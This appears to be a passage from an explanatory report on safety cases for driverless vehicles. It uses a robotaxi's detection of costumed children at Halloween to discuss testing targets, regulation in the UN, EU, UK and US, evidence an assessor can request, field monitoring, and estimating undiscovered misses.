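The German research project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for a driverless regional train. As Thomas and Conrad describe it, the argument rests on processes suited to perception, redundant components, tests with real and simulated data, monitoring in operation that includes OOD detection, and an understanding of why the system behaves as it does. The taxi's argument has counterparts to most of these. The main addition is the last one, which would help developers judge whether a model that detects a dinosaur costume will also detect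 a ghost costume.

The project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand a suitable objective, meaning the system may fail once in every 100 situations that require it to act. About 300 independent tests without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence.

A human train driver is a difficult benchmark to use because the target depends on how driver performance is estimated. Assuming one error per 1,000 hours would give a demanding target. But accident studies suggest that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to detect an obstacle and react in time. A target based on that figure would be much easier to meet. Road regulators also use the careful human driver as a benchmark, but nobody seems to have measured how often such drivers fail to notice children in costumes at dusk.

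Rail safety standards also call for evidence that neural networks can't supply in the usual form. For ordinary software, testers report how much of the code their tests run. In a neural network, processing a single random image may run most of the code, so a high percentage is almost no evidence of thorough testing. Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the ODD into very small parts, called micro-ODDs, and checking that the training data represent each one and that the model performs well in it. One micro-ODD could be "costumed child, dusk, wet residential street".

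### What regulators require in December 2026

The first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles are not yet in force. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to the underlying treaty that the approval rules, UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

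Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That summary mentions no particular weather or season. The draft sets no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The benchmark in the UN rules is a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

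*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is already binding in the European Union, lets manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human drivers and the state of the art. A public authority then decides whether to approve the vehicle, and it can't base approval on simulation alone. The manufacturer must also satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safe in any condition that can occur within the ODD but wasn't part of the tests.

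These rules come closest to naming seasonal conditions. They mention rain, snow, fog, shadows, time of day, light intensity and low sun that glares into cameras. Their definitions and list of ODD conditions don't mention costumes, decorations or festivals, but they require a vehicle to handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its ODD, which should include those that arise on Halloween.

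The definition of unreasonable risk is less clear. It refers to an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A manufacturer could take "overall" to permit averaging risk over the year, while an authority could take "situations" to require a separate comparison with manual driving on Halloween, which would better protect children in costumes.

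The EU scheme also limits most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible for self-parking cars to exceed that limit. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the authority tests the car with an object of that size. Testing for size covers only part of the difficulty of detecting a child whose suit hides their outline.

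In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or for safer roads overall. The Act does not mention seasonal conditions. The government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, so its authorisation scheme was still in preparation in late 2026.

The United States has no comparable federal approval for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. On 31 July 2026 the agency began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. Comments close on 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before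 the end of October 2027.

California requires a permit, and the deployment rules it adopted in 2018 had applicants identify common conditions in which their vehicles couldn't operate reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads. The DMV can also restrict a permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November. No rule in any of these places appears to mention Halloween, so whether anyone examines it depends on what the developer lists and what the assessor asks.

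### Defects an assessor can find

An assessor doesn't need to retrain the model to find a weak argument. Many defects are visible in the documents.

| Defect | How it shows | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Only average scores | One miss rate for all pedestrians | Miss rates by costume and light level |
| Testing shorter than a year | Recordings dated February to August | Recordings from the missing season, or a restriction on service |
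| The same costumes in training and test data | Shared recording dates or costume suppliers, and a nearly perfect score | Results for costumes set aside before training |
| A monitor credited without a measured detection rate | "The monitor detects unfamiliar inputs", with no figure for costumes | Detection and false-alarm rates for costumes |
| "Edge case" offered as an excuse | A failure report closed with that label and no further action | The expected number of encounters per year, and a safeguard |

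The safety case's calculation can be far off if nobody has measured how well a monitor works. For example, if the safety case assumes that the monitor catches 95% of misses but it catches only half, ten times as many misses go uncaught as assumed. The Tesla investigation shows that a company can install a monitor that fails to detect common conditions.

Under the European Commission's definition, edge cases are among the critical scenarios that a manufacturer has to consider, so calling a failure an "edge case" doesn't exempt the manufacturer from dealing with it.

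### Keeping the argument valid

A safety case describes one version of the software in a particular set of places. Both change, so developers need evidence from the field and a rule for when to reconsider the case.

Crashes are the clearest field indicator, but they come only after harm has occurred. Near misses are more frequent. Research that the European Commission presented to a UN working group in October 2026 tested simple indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle or object ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. A fleet operator could track these indicators on every trip, along with hard braking, monitor alarms and requests for remote assistance.

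Developers should also schedule a review before each season. For Halloween, they could start in July by reviewing last year's recordings, new street closures and costumes from recent films, then decide by early October whether to run the service normally, slow it down or restrict it. ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, but the legal deadlines are less frequent. An EU certificate for a manufacturer's safety management can last three years, although the authority may check at any time.

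Some events should reopen the case without waiting for the review:

- a taxi touches a costumed pedestrian
- the model repeatedly misses the same costume
- the company enters a new city, changes a camera or adjusts the monitor's threshold
- a safeguard fails more often than the argument assumes
- the number of misses exceeds a limit set in advance.

For the last of these, a permitted miss rate of 0.5% means about ten misses in 2,000 crossings. If 16 misses reopen the case, a model exactly at the permitted rate has about a 5% chance of triggering a review, and a model with twice that rate has an 84% chance. These figures assume independent misses, so a popular costume that the model repeatedly misses could trigger a review sooner.

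Writing the limit down in advance makes failures harder to explain away. For example, Waymo updated its software for school buses in November 2025. If its rule had been to reopen the safety case after one further violation, it would have had to do so by 11 December.

Every model update also needs new tests. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chipmaker Infineon and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, says that updates must trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions. The school-bus violations, which Waymo traced to a software release, show that an update can introduce unsafe behavior.

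Retesting is expensive, and regulators haven't settled how much of it an authority should oversee. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that authorities regulate how a company manages its AI, covering data, testing and changes, so that model updates wouldn't need renewed approval. Companies could then fix faults faster, but their own retesting would be the main protection against an update that makes the model worse.

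Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A model right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 600-crossing test. If a company tests nine such models in a year, each on new crossings, the chance that at least one passes is 37%. Reusing the same crossings doesn't solve this, because developers gradually tune the model to them. Developers should replace some of the costumes each year and record every failed attempt in the safety case.

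### Incidents that leave no record

The field indicators depend on the perception system they are supposed to check. If the model never detects a child, the log contains no distance or time to collision for that child. The EU regulation lists 17 kinds of event that a driverless car must record, including emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and requests to a remote operator. A taxi that passes 30 centimetres from an undetected child may record none of these events.

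The rule about 16 misses can fail if developers don't find every miss. Suppose a model misses an average of 20 children in 2,000 crossings, twice the permitted number, and the developers find only half of these misses. They would then see about ten, as they would with a model that just met the limit, and the chance of reopening the case would fall from 84% to 5%.

Developers can search for misses in two different ways and use the overlap to estimate how many they haven't found. One team might examine unexplained lidar clusters while another watches randomly chosen recordings from the same streets. If the first team finds 30 misses, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. Its 30 misses are therefore probably about 60% of the total, so the total is about 50. The two teams found 38 different misses between them, so about 12 remain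 undiscovered.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases. Both teams will miss a child who is hidden from the lidar and barely visible in the video. Reports from passengers, parents and police can help, since they don't depend on the taxi's sensors.

### Safety or paperwork

A safety case can be mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and contained serious errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages such mistakes, because people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

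Supporters of safety cases point to the North Sea. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and 167 men died, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and Britain made them compulsory. No offshore accident in British waters has since killed as many people. But the government also changed the regulator and many other safety rules around the same time, so this record can't be attributed to safety cases alone.

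The new UN rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a problem like Halloween costumes, which no fixed set of tests could cover. However, GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a British review in September 2026 found requirements in the UN regulation with no specific provision for assessing them. Draft guidance described in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have authorities judge each safety case on its own merits, so two authorities could reach different decisions on similar evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but regards them as the start of a framework rather than proof that the technology is safe.

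There seems to be no public study of whether robotaxi companies with better safety cases have fewer crashes. An assessor can still ask whether a company has ever changed a decision because of its safety case. If it has delayed a release, stopped its taxis from using a street or bought a new sensor because a claim failed, the safety case is probably doing some good. If all the claims have held since the first draft, the assessor should check who, if anyone, tried to disprove them.
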